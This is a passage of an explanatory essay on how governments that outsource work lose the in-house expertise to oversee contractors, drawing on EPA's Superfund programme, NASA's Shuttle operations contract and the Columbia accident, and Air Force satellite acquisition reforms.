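# The hollow state and the smart-buyer problem: how governments lose the expertise to oversee work they outsource

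## Contracting out, the hollow state and the smart buyer

Contracting out means that a government pays an outside organisation, usually a firm or a charity, to do public work, such as building an aircraft, clearing a chemical dump or looking after people with serious mental illness. The government still has to decide what to ask for, choose who will do it and judge the results. Since at least the early 1960s, officials and scholars have worried that an agency that gives up a kind of work may lose the knowledge it needs to make those decisions. The same worry now applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, as governments begin to hand work to them.

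In fiscal year 2025 the US federal government committed about $793 billion to contracts, $17.8 billion more than the year before after adjusting for inflation, according to *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency that works for Congress. Among products, the defence agencies spent most on fixed-wing aircraft and the civilian agencies on drugs and vaccines. Agencies awarded nearly $278 billion, or about 35 percent of the total, without competition, by a Congressional Research Service count that Legis1 reported in June 2026. That share has stayed between 31 and 38 percent every year for a decade.

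### Why governments contract out

Public debate about contracting is usually about price and quality. H. Brinton Milward, a scholar of public management at the University of Arizona, wrote in Government Executive's *Can Public Policy Survive Without Government?* (2015) that governments hope firms and nonprofits will deliver services "better, faster and cheaper" and offer a way round slow bureaucracies. It is harder to say whether contractors are cheaper. Donald Kettl, a political scientist who has written on contracting since the 1990s, told a House subcommittee in *Contracting Fairness* (2016) that there was no agreed method for comparing the costs. One watchdog group had found government employees less expensive in 33 of the 35 occupations it surveyed, but Kettl had no doubt that contracting saves money in other cases. Contracting also lets an agency bring in skills for a few years without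 hiring anyone for a career.

Governments also contract out for reasons that have little to do with who does the job better. Paul Light, who studies the federal workforce, told a Senate subcommittee in *An Update on the Bush Administration's Competitive Sourcing Initiative* (2003) that outsourcing drives, like hiring freezes and personnel ceilings, were part of a long effort to keep the government's headcount down. A contractor's employees do not count against a ceiling. An agency that contracts for this reason is probably also short of people to supervise the contract.

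Pay is also a problem. A group of senior officials under David Bell, President Kennedy's budget director, reviewed federal research contracts in the Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962), later called the Bell Report. Federal research spending had grown from about $100 million a year in the late 1930s to over $10 billion, and outside institutions did more than 80 percent of the work. The government could not match the salaries its contractors offered scientists and engineers. Bell's group still thought heavy reliance on contracts was in the national interest, as long as full-time officials kept firm control of the programmes.

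### From specification to acceptance

A contract passes through four stages. Suppose an agency wants a firm to clean up a piece of contaminated land. It first writes a specification that states which chemicals the firm must remove, to what concentration and by what date. It then selects a supplier, which means working out whether the lowest bidder is efficient or has misread the problem. While the firm works, the agency monitors progress and cost. The last stage is acceptance, when somebody tests the soil, decides whether it meets the specification and releases the final payment.

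Erik-Hans Klijn, a Dutch scholar of public management, points out in *Governing Networks in the Hollow State* that contracting out assumes a buyer who can specify the product and monitor the contractor, though neither ability can be taken for granted. Klijn's example is a ten-year fight in the Netherlands over zinc that washes off building materials into water. Ministries, local bodies and the zinc industry each relied on their own research, and they disagreed even about how much zinc occurs naturally. No official could have written a specification for the solution, because the parties had not agreed on what the problem was. Klijn concludes that contracting suits only cases where people already agree on the facts and the type of solution. That seems too strict for research and weapons work, where governments routinely sign contracts for things nobody has yet made, although the uncertainty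 causes them other problems.

Even with a clear specification, an agency faces what economists call the principal–agent problem. The agency (the principal) hires a contractor (the agent) to act for it, but the contractor knows more than the agency about its own effort and costs. Contractors ultimately seek private gain, as RAND's *A Call to Revitalize the Engines of Government* (2008) puts it, and their interests may differ from the government's. The agency can try to align those interests by tying payment to something it can measure, but this helps only if the measure reflects what the agency wants.

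The US Office of Personnel Management hired a company, U.S. Investigative Services, to vet people for security clearances, and tied part of the payment to the number of clearances the company approved. Kettl recounts that later investigations found the company had for years certified investigations as complete when they were not, a practice its staff called "flushing". The people it cleared included Edward Snowden, who leaked classified documents from the National Security Agency, and Aaron Alexis, who killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. The agency could easily count finished files, but it would have had to check the contents of some of them to learn whether the investigations had been done.

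Contracting out often involves a chain of principals and agents. Keith Provan and Milward describe one in *Do Networks Really Work?* (2001), a study of local health and welfare services. Funders and officials are the principals, the organisations that run the services are the agents, and clients receive the care. Often an administrative body between the funders and the providers distributes the money, acting as the funders' agent and the providers' principal. Information can be lost at each extra link in the chain.

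The form of payment determines which party bears the risk of cost overruns. Under a fixed-price contract, the two sides agree on a sum in advance. In the example, suppose the agency agrees to pay $10 million for a clean site. The firm keeps $2 million if the job costs it $8 million, and loses $2 million if the job costs $12 million. This gives the firm a strong reason to keep costs down and to skip any work the specification leaves out, so the agency needs a sound specification and the skill to test the result against it.

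Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the agency pays the firm's allowable costs, commonly with a fee on top. This suits work that nobody can price beforehand. If no one knows how many drums of solvent lie under the field, a careful firm may refuse a fixed price or add a large margin. So the agency agrees to cover costs, which both sides expect to be $10 million, plus a fee of $500,000. The firm then finds twice as many drums as expected, and the final bill is $14.5 million, including the fee. The firm loses nothing from the overrun, and the agency needs to know whether $14 million was a reasonable price for that much digging.

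Agencies have used both cost-reimbursement and fixed-price contracts for the same kind of work. When GAO compared hazardous-waste cleanups in 1998, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reimbursed its contractors' allowable costs and received detailed invoices. The Army Corps of Engineers had traditionally negotiated fixed prices and paid for the portion of work completed. Fixed-price contracts take less bookkeeping, but an official still has to be able to tell how much of the work is complete.

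US acquisition officials distinguish between oversight and insight. Oversight means directing and checking a contractor's work. For example, a government engineer might visit the site, take separate soil samples and order the firm to dig deeper. Insight means monitoring the work through data the contractor supplies, so the engineer would instead read the firm's own laboratory results in an office. Insight needs fewer people and interferes less with the work, but it relies on data from the contractor, who has the most to gain from good results. Only someone who knows what such data normally look like will notice when they are odd.

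### Two meanings of "hollow state"

In 1993 Milward, Provan and a co-author took the idea of the "hollow corporation", which leaves the making of its products to other firms, and applied it to governments that leave public services to others. Terry (2005), in *The Thinning of Administrative Institutions in the Hollow State*, traces the term "hollow state" to that work and says it refers to how far governments are directly involved in providing services. Milward and Provan (2000), in *Governing the Hollow State*, call it a metaphor for the growing use of third parties, often nonprofits, to deliver social services and act in the state's name.

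Their main evidence came from mental health care. American states had traditionally kept people with serious mental illness in state-run hospitals, often for many years. From the 1960s the states began to close or shrink those hospitals, and outside organisations gradually took over the care of former patients under contract. *Network evolution and performance under public contracting for mental health services* (Provan, Milward and Isett, 2006) sketches this history. By the 1990s whole local systems relied on these contracts. Milward wrote that one could "wander around these systems for days" without meeting a government employee who delivered care.

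*A Preliminary Theory of Interorganizational Network Effectiveness* (Provan and Milward, 1995) compared the mental health systems of four US cities. It drew on surveys, interviews, documents and observation, and measured success by outcomes that samples of clients, their families and their case managers reported. *Managing the hollow state* (Milward and Provan, 2003) revisited the theory after a four-year study of one city's system. Milward concluded from this research that government can get reasonable performance from both nonprofits and firms if arrangements are stable, if control runs through a strong link between the government and the lead contractor, and if there is enough money for the number of clients. Milward adds that creating these conditions takes a great deal of forethought. Four cities are a small sample for a general rule, but they are enough to show that a hollow state in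 this sense need not fail.

Provan and Milward observed that the public bodies funding health and human services only loosely monitored and evaluated the private agencies that provided most of them. The clients were homeless or ill and had little political influence, so networks of these agencies often tried to satisfy more influential people by holding costs down and avoiding visibly bad outcomes. A funder that hears about a service only when something goes publicly wrong will have a poor idea of its ordinary quality.

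In Britain, the phrase took on a more constitutional meaning. In a 1994 article, "The Hollowing Out of the State", the political scientist R. A. W. Rhodes argued that reforms under Margaret Thatcher and John Major were weakening central government. Ministers had privatised industries, limited officials' discretion and moved much of the civil service's work down to semi-separate executive agencies, while other functions were passing up to the European Union. Rhodes feared that so many separate organisations would duplicate one another's work and make it unclear who was accountable for what, until the centre lost political control. Rhodes also predicted that governments would see the danger and return to more traditional bureaucracy, but a commentary from the LSE notes that this has not happened.

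Saward (1997), in *In search of the hollow crown*, objected that much of this was not a loss. Thatcher and Major wanted these changes and pushed them through, which looks more like a strong centre than a hollow one. Saward argued that "hollowing out" is meaningful only as a claim about capacity, meaning whether the people at the centre can still get the rest of the system to do what they want. Counting the tasks that have moved elsewhere does not measure that capacity.

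Saward was writing about political control, but the point also applies to knowledge. Over time, writers also began to use "hollow" to describe the loss of the expertise a government needs to deal with its suppliers. Terry, whose meaning falls somewhere between the two, warned that business-style reforms were leaving "thin" institutions that lacked the capacity for good administration. *Stop Outsourcing Know-How* (2004), an opinion piece in Government Executive, states the second meaning directly. It argues that when the Defense Department and NASA cut their in-house technical work, they lost "decision competence", the ability to define the problem, choose an approach and confirm that the solution works.

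A government can rely heavily on contractors without losing the expertise to oversee them. In 1962 contractors already did four-fifths of federal research, and Bell's group accepted that provided the government kept scientists and engineers "fully qualified to weigh the views and advice of technical specialists". The group also saw a "serious trend toward eroding the competence" of the government's own laboratories, so the fear is some thirty years older than the phrase "hollow state". But it thought better pay and more challenging work could reverse the erosion without cuts to contracting. It is therefore clearer to use "hollow state" only for a government that acts mainly through outside organisations, and to call the other condition a loss of in-house expertise. Whether the first tends to produce the second is an empirical question.

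### Kettl's smart buyer

Kettl gave the smart-buyer problem its best-known form in *Sharing Power* (1993). Reformers on the left and right were then urging governments to hand over work to the private sector and rely on competition. Kettl replied that the federal government had been doing so since the Second World War, with less success than the advocates promised, and had often been a poor judge of what it bought. To be a smart buyer, a government that contracts out work must be able to answer three questions, which Vann (2011), in *Institutional Dimensions of the Government's 'Smart Buyer' Problem*, sums up as what to buy, whom to buy it from and what it has bought.

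How much expertise a buyer needs depends on the market. Someone who buys printer paper needs hardly any, because many firms sell it, the price is public, and a bad supplier is easy to replace. Kettl argues that the conditions for competition usually do not hold for the kinds of work that government contracts out. Bell's group had found an extreme case in the aircraft industry, where military sales made up 99.2 percent of the Martin Company's business in 1958. When there is one customer, a handful of suppliers and a product that does not exist yet, the price is a poor guide to value, and the buyer may not be able to switch suppliers (economists call this lock-in). The buyer then has to make judgements that it could otherwise have left to competition. If it cannot, Kettl warns, the government risks losing its sovereignty to its suppliers.

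The less perfect the market, the more the buyer needs to know. Kettl tested this on routine goods and services, a federal telephone system, contracting by state and local governments, the Superfund cleanup programme and the production of nuclear weapons. Problems of governance and management grew as the markets became less perfect, with Superfund and nuclear weapons at the far end. A handful of case studies cannot rule out other explanations, since cleaning up poisoned land and making warheads would be hard for anyone. In 2016 Kettl added a rougher check, using GAO's list of the federal activities most prone to waste and mismanagement. By Kettl's own classification, half of the 32 areas then on the list suffered from ineffective contract management, and stronger contract management had been essential in half of the 24 cases that had left it.

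Kettl's remedy was a smarter government, not a larger one. Steven Kelman, another procurement scholar, later replied to Kettl on how much a buyer must be able to do itself. Buying is also divided among several offices within a government, which complicates the remedy. In the five acquisition programmes that Vann studied, the programme, contracting and budget offices each helped answer the three questions, and each followed its own rules and habits. Knowledge in one office does not automatically reach the other two.

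### Superfund

EPA's Superfund programme illustrates these problems. Congress created it in 1980 to clean up the country's most dangerous hazardous waste sites. By 1991 it was a $15 billion effort that took a quarter of EPA's budget, and GAO counted it among the 16 federal programmes most vulnerable to fraud, waste and abuse. The contracts were a large part of the reason. They had a potential value of almost $10 billion and were cost-reimbursable, which GAO said can "give contractors little incentive to control costs".

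That form of contract was defensible, since nobody knows what lies under a dump until someone digs. But it meant that EPA needed its own estimate of what a cleanup should cost. GAO found that the agency relied too much on the contractors' estimates, which were of little use for judging whether their bills were fair.

EPA also misjudged how much to buy. It signed many long-term cleanup contracts, partly to avoid running short of capacity later and partly so that it could drop firms that performed badly. Keeping several suppliers available was, on its face, smart buying, but the expected work never arrived. GAO (1993) traced the error to EPA's original estimates, which had not accounted for changes in the agency's own policy. The firms still charged for managing their contracts, and in fiscal year 1990 programme management made up 29 percent of the contracts' cost that year. After Congress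 stepped in, EPA worked with the firms to cut the share to 15 percent by fiscal year 1992. GAO put the reductions over two years at about $30 million.

In an earlier audit of the whole agency, *The Environmental Protection Agency Should Better Manage Its Use of Contractors*, GAO found that EPA had not carried out reviews to make sure that contractors' employees were not setting policy or doing other work that belonged to federal staff. GAO did not say that contractors had taken over this work, but without the reviews EPA could not rule it out.

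EPA responded by reorganising, changing its procedures and setting up internal groups to oversee contract management. GAO told Congress that these efforts had merit but were only a beginning, and that following through was something EPA "has repeatedly failed to do in the past". A later audit by EPA itself still described a "cultural dependence" on level-of-effort contracts, in which a contractor sells hours of work rather than a finished result. The auditors wrote that EPA would have to define its needs better and estimate costs adequately to move away from these contracts.

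Both jobs require people who know how a cleanup works. At EPA, technical programme staff rather than contract specialists supervised the contractors day to day, so hiring more contract specialists could have only a limited effect. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which then advised Congress on technical questions, had written in 1989 that because Superfund work is so technical, managing the contracts well requires "independent technical expertise of government workers". Any discussion of the contractors, OTA wrote, therefore has to include EPA's own workforce.

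## How an agency loses expertise when contractors do the work

EPA needed technical knowledge that engineers mostly pick up on the job. They estimate a cost, see the real figure a few months later and do better the next time. They pass a part at inspection and later find out whether it held. A contractor's report gives the results of such work but rarely explains how the people who did it knew what to look for.

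When an agency hires a firm to do the work, the hands-on practice moves to the firm. For a few years the agency may still oversee the work well, because the people checking it used to do it. But some of them retire, and others join the contractor because the engineering now happens there. A hiring ceiling may prevent the agency from replacing them. New recruits find that the junior jobs have gone, because routine work is the easiest to specify and agencies tend to contract it out first. Beginners used to learn by doing that routine work, so the agency still has senior posts but has lost its way of training people to fill them. The remaining staff may be unable to judge whether a weld will hold, even if they become very good at handling the contractor's reports, schedules and invoices, which now take up their days.

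NASA's Space Shuttle programme went through most of these steps in the 1990s. The case is unusually well documented because, after the Shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, investigators spent nearly seven months examining how NASA had run the programme.

### The Space Flight Operations Contract

NASA had always depended on contractors. In 1964, during the Moon programme, it had 32,000 civil servants and 79,000 contractor employees, according to a report by the engineers' union IFPTE (2003). But in those years NASA's own staff also did research and testing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) credits this hands-on experience with giving the agency the ability to oversee its contractors.

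NASA was short of money by the 1990s, and the Shuttle programme's budget lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power in the decade before the 2003 Columbia accident. Daniel Goldin, who ran NASA from 1992 to 2001, also had a reasonable technical argument for contracting out. He thought NASA's engineers should develop new things rather than repeatedly prepare the same vehicle for flight. If a firm took over Shuttle operations, they could work on the space station and eventually on a mission to Mars.

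In 1995 a committee led by Christopher Kraft, a flight director from NASA's early years, called the Shuttle "a mature and reliable system" that needed much less NASA oversight. The programme was then managing 86 contracts with 56 firms, and the committee recommended putting Shuttle operations under a single firm. NASA's safety advisory panel replied that the Shuttle might never be mature enough for NASA to freeze its design. José Garcia, a senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, wrote to President Clinton to defend the existing system, in which a government team and a contractor team checked each other's work. Garcia admitted that this was expensive, but thought it was the main reason for the Shuttle's success.

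Lockheed Martin and Rockwell, the two largest Shuttle operations contractors, set up a jointly owned company called United Space Alliance, and NASA awarded it the Space Flight Operations Contract without competition. (Boeing soon bought Rockwell's half.) The contract took effect in October 1996, and by 2003 its total value had reached $12.8 billion. NASA reimbursed the company's costs and paid fees for good performance, which the company could earn only after passing a series of safety "gates." The company also kept 35 percent of any savings it made. It prepared the orbiters (the winged vehicles that carried the crew), assembled the booster rockets, planned missions and trained astronauts. NASA still owned the vehicles, managed the overall safety process and decided whether to launch.

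The contract moved NASA a long way from oversight of the contractor's work towards insight into it. The Congressional Budget Office (2003) listed the tasks that passed from NASA to the contractor: 425 in flight operations, 305 in ground operations and 38 in logistics. Before the contract, a NASA manager for each Shuttle subsystem handled every technical problem with it and took part in daily decisions. Afterwards, these managers were less involved in daily decisions and mainly oversaw design changes and resolved in-flight anomalies.

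NASA also inspected less. Before 1989 each launch required about 44,000 mandatory government inspections. NASA had already halved that number by the mid-1990s, and after the contract began it cut the number again, to about 8,500. Before 1997 NASA and contractor staff each examined the heat-resistant tiles that covered much of the orbiter after a flight, and NASA decided which ones to repair or replace. Afterwards the contractor examined the tiles and made that decision, and NASA looked at them only in a final check before the next launch. The Congressional Budget Office notes that the contractor carried out as many inspections as before, so NASA had dropped only a duplicate. The second inspection may well have been a wasteful way to find bad tiles, but NASA's inspectors had also learned from it what a flight does to a tile.

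The savings were smaller than NASA had promised. In 1996 its managers spoke of saving $500 million to $1 billion a year by the early 2000s. The Board cites an estimate that the contract saved a little over $1 billion in total over its first six years.

### The Shuttle workforce, 1993 to 2002

The Board published a count of the civil servants and contractor employees who worked on the Shuttle each year. The last column here shows the number of contractor employees per civil servant.

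| Year | NASA civil servants | Contractor employees | Contractor employees per civil servant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 3,781 | 26,310 | 7.0 |
| 1996 | 2,596 | 21,029 | 8.1 |
| 1999 | 1,777 | 16,291 | 9.2 |
| 2002 | 1,718 | 15,744 | 9.2 |

The number of civil servants on the Shuttle programme fell by 55 percent and the number of contractor employees by 40 percent. Contractors therefore did not simply replace civil servants, but each remaining civil servant had about a third more contractor staff to oversee. If both groups had shrunk at the same rate, NASA would have had about 2,260 civil servants on the programme in 2002, about 540 more than it did. The cuts were deepest at headquarters, where the Shuttle staff fell from 120 to 12.

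NASA reduced its staff across the agency through ordinary departures, early retirement and buyouts, which are cash payments to people who agree to leave. It also froze hiring for most of the decade. These methods avoid layoffs, but employees largely decide which skills the agency loses, and hardly any young people join. A headcount therefore does not show which skills were lost. IFPTE counted 14,268 departures from NASA during the downsizing and 8,173 hires.

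GAO's *Space Shuttle* (2000) reports that in the NASA office that included the Shuttle programme, workers over 60 outnumbered those under 30 by more than two to one. NASA was short of people in avionics, mechanical engineering, computer systems and software assurance, and it admitted that it no longer had enough staff to oversee the contractor adequately. A team that reviewed the Shuttle for NASA in late 1999 found important technical areas that were "one-deep", so a single retirement could end NASA's knowledge of them. The team urged NASA to fill the gaps mainly with its own employees.

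NASA stopped the cuts in December 1999 and began to hire. It planned to add the equivalent of 95 full-time employees to the Shuttle programme in 2000 and sought authority for another 278 the year after. But a new engineer could take two years or more to train, and the experienced staff who would have to train them were already overworked. In September 2001 GAO told Congress that many of the additional staff were new and would still need considerable training. People also kept leaving, and the programme had slightly fewer civil servants in 2002 than when the cuts stopped.

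Goldin and George Abbey, the director of the Johnson Space Center in Houston, had started an in-house project called the X-38 partly to give young engineers hands-on experience. It was a prototype rescue vehicle for the space station's crew. In 2001 a White House plan to control the station's costs recommended cancelling it. The engineers' union, IFPTE, later complained that NASA's young employees had too few mentors to teach them contract oversight, while the hands-on work went to contractors. The union had an interest in saying so because it represented the civil servants whose jobs were at stake, but its complaint fits GAO's figures on age and training.

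Ron Dittemore, who managed the Shuttle programme, thought the split in skills called for more contracting out. He thought NASA was unlikely ever to take back the responsibilities it had handed over, and in September 2001 he proposed moving another 700 to 900 NASA employees, including astronauts, flight directors and safety staff, into a private organisation that would manage human space flight. Skills divided between two employers are indeed hard to use together, but the plan still relied on NASA to make independent safety assessments of the private operator. Richard Blomberg, who chaired NASA's safety advisory panel, told a House subcommittee in 2002 that assessing the operator's risks would take technically experienced government staff. According to IFPTE, he added that such staff are hard to develop and keep once the private sector runs all the operations.

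### Expertise as a stock

A simple model shows why the loss takes years to appear. Treat an agency's expertise as a stock, like water in a tank. Each year some of it drains away as people leave or lose practice, and some flows in as people learn from the work the agency still does itself. In symbols:

E(next year) = E(this year) − d × E(this year) + g × s

Here E is expertise, d is the share of it lost each year, s is the share of the work the agency does in-house, and g is what its staff would learn in a year if they did all the work. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from NASA data. Suppose expertise starts at 100, the agency loses 10 percent a year (d = 0.10), and its staff gain 10 points a year when they do all the work (g = 10). An agency that does everything itself stays at 100, because it loses 10 points and gains 10 each year.

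If the agency contracts out 80 percent of the work, it still loses ten points in the first year but gains only two, ending at 92. The next year it loses 9.2 points, gains two and ends at 84.8. The table extends the calculation to the tenth year and adds two other cases. In the last row the agency also offers buyouts, which double the loss rate to 20 percent for the first three years.

| Share of work kept in-house | Start | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
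|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 100 | 95 | 86 | 80 | 67 |
| 20% | 100 | 92 | 78 | 67 | 48 |
| 20%, with buyouts in years 1–3 | 100 | 82 | 56 | 49 | 37 |

Any savings from outsourcing are already in the budget in the first year, but an agency that keeps a fifth of the work loses only 8 percent of its expertise that year and takes more than nine years to lose half. A manager who judges the contract after two or three years will probably conclude that oversight is still working well, because most of the overseers learned the job under the old system. The Shuttle flew for more than six years under the new contract before the accident.

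If nothing else changes, the stock keeps falling towards 20, the level at which a 10 percent loss equals the two points gained. If the agency took all the work back after ten years, it would need another ten to recover from 48 to 82. A real recovery would probably start more slowly, because the model assumes that people learn at full speed from the first day, while GAO found that new engineers take two years or more to train.

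How fast the agency loses expertise depends heavily on the assumed loss rate. If it loses 5 percent a year, and its staff also learn half as fast so that an agency doing all its own work stays level, an agency that keeps a fifth of the work still has 68 points after ten years. The model leaves out ways of learning without doing the work, such as hiring people from the contractor or watching the contractor closely. It also reduces expertise to a single number, which cannot show the "one-deep" problem, because an agency can have a respectable average and nobody who understands a particular valve.

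### The foam strike and the Crater analysis

About 82 seconds after Columbia launched on its last flight, a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and hit the front edge of the left wing, breaking its heat protection. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere sixteen days later, hot air got in through the breach and melted the wing's aluminium structure, and all seven crew members died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives the organisational causes as much weight as this physical one.

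Engineers saw the strike on launch film the next day. NASA relied on Boeing engineers to estimate the possible damage, using a model called Crater. The foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed to model. Boeing had just moved responsibility for the analysis from Huntington Beach, California, to Houston, and few of its experienced engineers were willing to relocate. In an October 2002 risk assessment, the Shuttle programme had predicted that the move would make flights riskier until the end of 2003. The Houston engineers did the analysis without guidance from California for the first time on Columbia's last flight, and nobody asked the California team for help.

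So the contractor had lost expertise, much as an agency does, when its experienced people stayed behind and their replacements had too little training. NASA could not make up for this because its engineers and managers did not know the Crater model and, in the Board's judgement, lacked the training to evaluate its results. Some who signed off on the analysis had trouble understanding it. Somebody at NASA who had used the model would probably have objected at once to applying it so far outside its tested range. This is the closest link in the Columbia case between a loss of in-house expertise and a bad decision.

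Subcontracting left another gap in the Shuttle's safety analysis. United Space Alliance was responsible for the analysis and delegated the study of hazards to Boeing. From 2001 NASA no longer required Boeing to analyse hazards to the Shuttle as a whole, so Boeing studied each subsystem separately. This method easily misses dangers such as a piece of one component flying off and breaking another. An older hazard report did cover debris strikes, but the Board found it useless for making decisions.

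The Board concluded from such findings that years of staff cuts and outsourcing had removed the "layers of experience and hands-on systems knowledge" that once allowed NASA to oversee safety. It said NASA had come to depend more on contractors to assess risks while its own ability to spot safety problems shrank. IFPTE quotes John Logsdon, a member of the Board, as saying that NASA made a mistake when it turned its responsibilities over to a contractor and "did insight instead of oversight".

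### How much of this was due to outsourcing

The contract cannot explain most of the staff cuts. The programme lost 2,063 civil service posts between 1993 and 2002, and 1,185 of them had gone by the end of fiscal year 1996, the day before the contract took effect. The Congressional Budget Office also concluded that most of the reductions came before the contract. NASA cut its staff because its budget was shrinking, and it adopted the contract largely for the same reason.

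But NASA's oversight kept thinning afterwards. The Congressional Budget Office counted 1,604 civil servants associated with the contract in 1997 and 1,191 in 2002, a fall of 26 percent. Over the same years the contractor workforce rose from 12,207 to 12,958, partly because the contract expanded in 1998. The number of contractor employees per civil servant therefore rose from 7.6 to 10.9. Budget cuts had begun to reduce NASA's capacity by 1991, before Goldin took office, and the contract gave the agency a reason to let the decline continue.

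The foam came from the external tank, which United Space Alliance did not manage. NASA had planned to add the tank to the company's contract but never did. The Board says that the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the tank, successfully resisted the move. NASA told the Congressional Budget Office that it preferred to manage contracts with a lot of development work separately, and some officials cited a 1999 review that had faulted the Air Force for too little engineering oversight of its launch contracts. Separate management did not prevent the foam problem. The number of civil servants working on the Shuttle at Marshall had also fallen over the decade, from 874 to 337.

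A more serious objection to blaming outsourcing is that NASA still had engineers who saw the danger, so more in-house expertise would have helped only if managers had listened. After the foam strike, engineers at several NASA centres began to study it without waiting for orders, and some asked the Defense Department for images of the wing. Shuttle managers cancelled the request, so the engineers had to show that Columbia was in danger without images that might have revealed the damage. The managers had seen foam hit the shuttle on earlier flights without disaster and had come to regard it as a maintenance problem.

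The Challenger accident in 1986, long before the cuts of the 1990s, supports the same conclusion. On the eve of the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the solid rocket motors, rightly recommended a delay because cold might affect the rubber seals. NASA managers challenged the engineers, and Thiokol's own managers overruled them. The Board thought that NASA's dependence on Thiokol's assessment and Thiokol's dependence on NASA's business had both distorted the decision.

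The Board attributed the Columbia accident to several causes and did not say how much of it was due to outsourcing. It found that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". It also blamed tight budgets, years of uncertainty about when NASA would replace the Shuttle, and pressure to launch a section of the space station by February 2004. It found no evidence that combining many contracts under one firm had "by itself" added technical risk, but it did find that the transfer of responsibilities had complicated the programme and created barriers to communication. NASA had made the transfer in the mistaken belief that the Shuttle was mature enough to monitor from a distance.

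These findings support the claim that outsourcing and staff cuts together left NASA less able to check its contractors' work, and the Crater analysis is good evidence of that. They do not show that NASA would have saved Columbia if it had kept the work in-house. IFPTE said that the Board's report "indirectly supports" its view of outsourcing, which is true as far as NASA's weaker oversight is concerned but goes too far if applied to the loss of Columbia.

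The Board's organisational recommendations fit this reading. It called for an independent engineering authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule, to set technical standards and verify that each launch was ready. It did not tell NASA to take Shuttle operations back from United Space Alliance. One of its models was the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research centre outside the civil service that checks Air Force rockets before launch. The corporation had 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, so it could analyse problems itself when the Air Force needed a second opinion. Rockets in that programme failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial rockets, though the comparison is rough because the two groups may have differed in other ways.

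## Deciding what to buy: US military and spy satellites

NASA let its expertise run down when the Shuttle was already flying. An agency that orders a new kind of satellite needs expertise before anything is built, because it has to decide what to ask for. In the 1990s the US Air Force and the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which buys and operates American spy satellites, left much of that decision to contractors. Two large programmes from those years, one for spy satellites and one for satellites that detect missile launches, went billions of dollars over budget.

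### From a need to a specification

An intelligence analyst can state a need in ordinary words, such as knowing whether an army is moving towards a border. Before engineers can design a satellite, somebody has to turn that need into requirements: how small an object the pictures must show, how much ground the satellite must cover in a day and how quickly the pictures must reach the analyst. The Pentagon calls the most important of these numbers key performance parameters.

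A satellite's specifications depend on one another. In the late 1990s the NRO began Future Imagery Architecture (FIA), a programme to replace its imaging satellites, and early in the design the engineers lowered a planned orbit. Olsen's *Future Imagery Architecture Lessons Learned*, a declassified file that opens with a liaison official's memo to Congress, explains that each picture then covered less ground. The satellite also needed more fuel for the lower orbit, and the extra weight made it less agile. Together these effects sharply reduced the area it could photograph within a region. To judge whether the change was worthwhile, an official would have to weigh these losses against the benefits of the lower orbit, which requires an understanding of orbits, fuel and optics.

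Like EPA at its Superfund sites, the buyer also needs its own cost estimate, because a bidder whose costs the government reimburses has good reason to quote low. An independent estimator can start from what similar satellites cost, but adjusting for whatever is new takes engineering judgement. The NRO's estimators put their typical error at about 15 percent, and a review panel put it at 22 percent for major new developments. Several Senate staff members doubted that the estimators were even that accurate.

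A buyer can skip most of this for a product already on sale by stating the performance it wants and leaving the rest to the contractor, because somebody has shown that the performance is possible and at what price. If nobody has built the satellite, the buyer can't tell from a performance target whether anyone can meet it, what that will cost or what the buyer would have to give up elsewhere.

Even writing the requirements takes expertise. In 2002 a group of specialists reviewed the 140 operational requirements for the new missile-warning satellites and concluded that the design would not fully meet four of them in some situations. One of the four was to predict where certain missiles would land. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2003), programme officials told auditors that these four requirements were badly written or defined. The officials started rewriting them six years after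 the programme began.

### Total System Performance Responsibility

For decades the Pentagon had told its suppliers in detail how to design and test equipment. Defence firms complained that these military specifications added 20 to 30 percent to costs and did little for the finished product. William Perry, the defence secretary, began to drop them in the mid-1990s. At about the same time the Air Force took up an approach called Total System Performance Responsibility (TSPR), which made the prime contractor, the firm that holds the main contract and manages the subcontractors, responsible for the performance of the whole system. The National Academies' *Why Owning the Technical Baseline for Acquisition Programs Is Important*, the record of an Air Force workshop, describes the reasoning. If the government specified the performance of the finished product properly, it could leave the design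 and the working methods to the firm and stop paying its own staff to duplicate the firm's work. (Under a related arrangement, a "lead systems integrator" designs and buys a whole set of systems for the government.)

This made some sense. A firm usually knows its own factory better than a government engineer does, and a firm that answers for the whole system cannot blame the customer when the parts do not fit. But the approach depended on properly written specifications, and the Air Force was cutting the staff who would have to write them.

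Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force acquisition official, led the reforms through a series of initiatives called "Lightning Bolts". One aimed to halve the size of programme offices, the government teams that each manage one system. According to the National Academies, the Air Force told the offices to have no more than 150 people, and the cuts fell mainly on engineers.

In March 1999 Druyun gave a Senate subcommittee a progress report, *Air Force Acquisition Reform* (Druyun 1999). The Air Force's acquisition and support workforce had shrunk by 34 percent in ten years, and she expected the total cut to reach 44 percent by 2003. She reported that the reforms had saved or avoided $30 billion in costs, and she credited much of that to the move from oversight to insight. Her main example of TSPR was the AMRAAM air-to-air missile. Its average price had fallen from $750,000 to under $400,000, and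 its programme office had cut its staff by 39 percent.

The AMRAAM missile is weaker evidence for TSPR than it looks. Druyun's own figures show that its price also depended on how many missiles foreign governments bought. A missile ordered in 1999 would cost the Air Force $512,000 if foreign buyers took 600 that year and $684,000 if they took none. Foreign buyers had ordered 228. AMRAAM was also already in production, so the Air Force knew what it could do and roughly what it should cost, whereas a new satellite has no such record.

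Druyun also reported that in 1997 the Air Force had cut a list of core systems-engineering functions from 21 to ten. In her statement, the list defined the work that the Air Force could give to federally funded research centres such as the Aerospace Corporation, although the National Academies' summary of her testimony reads as though these were functions of the Air Force's own staff. She added that, for space programmes, the Air Force had no engineers of its own to replace those at the centres.

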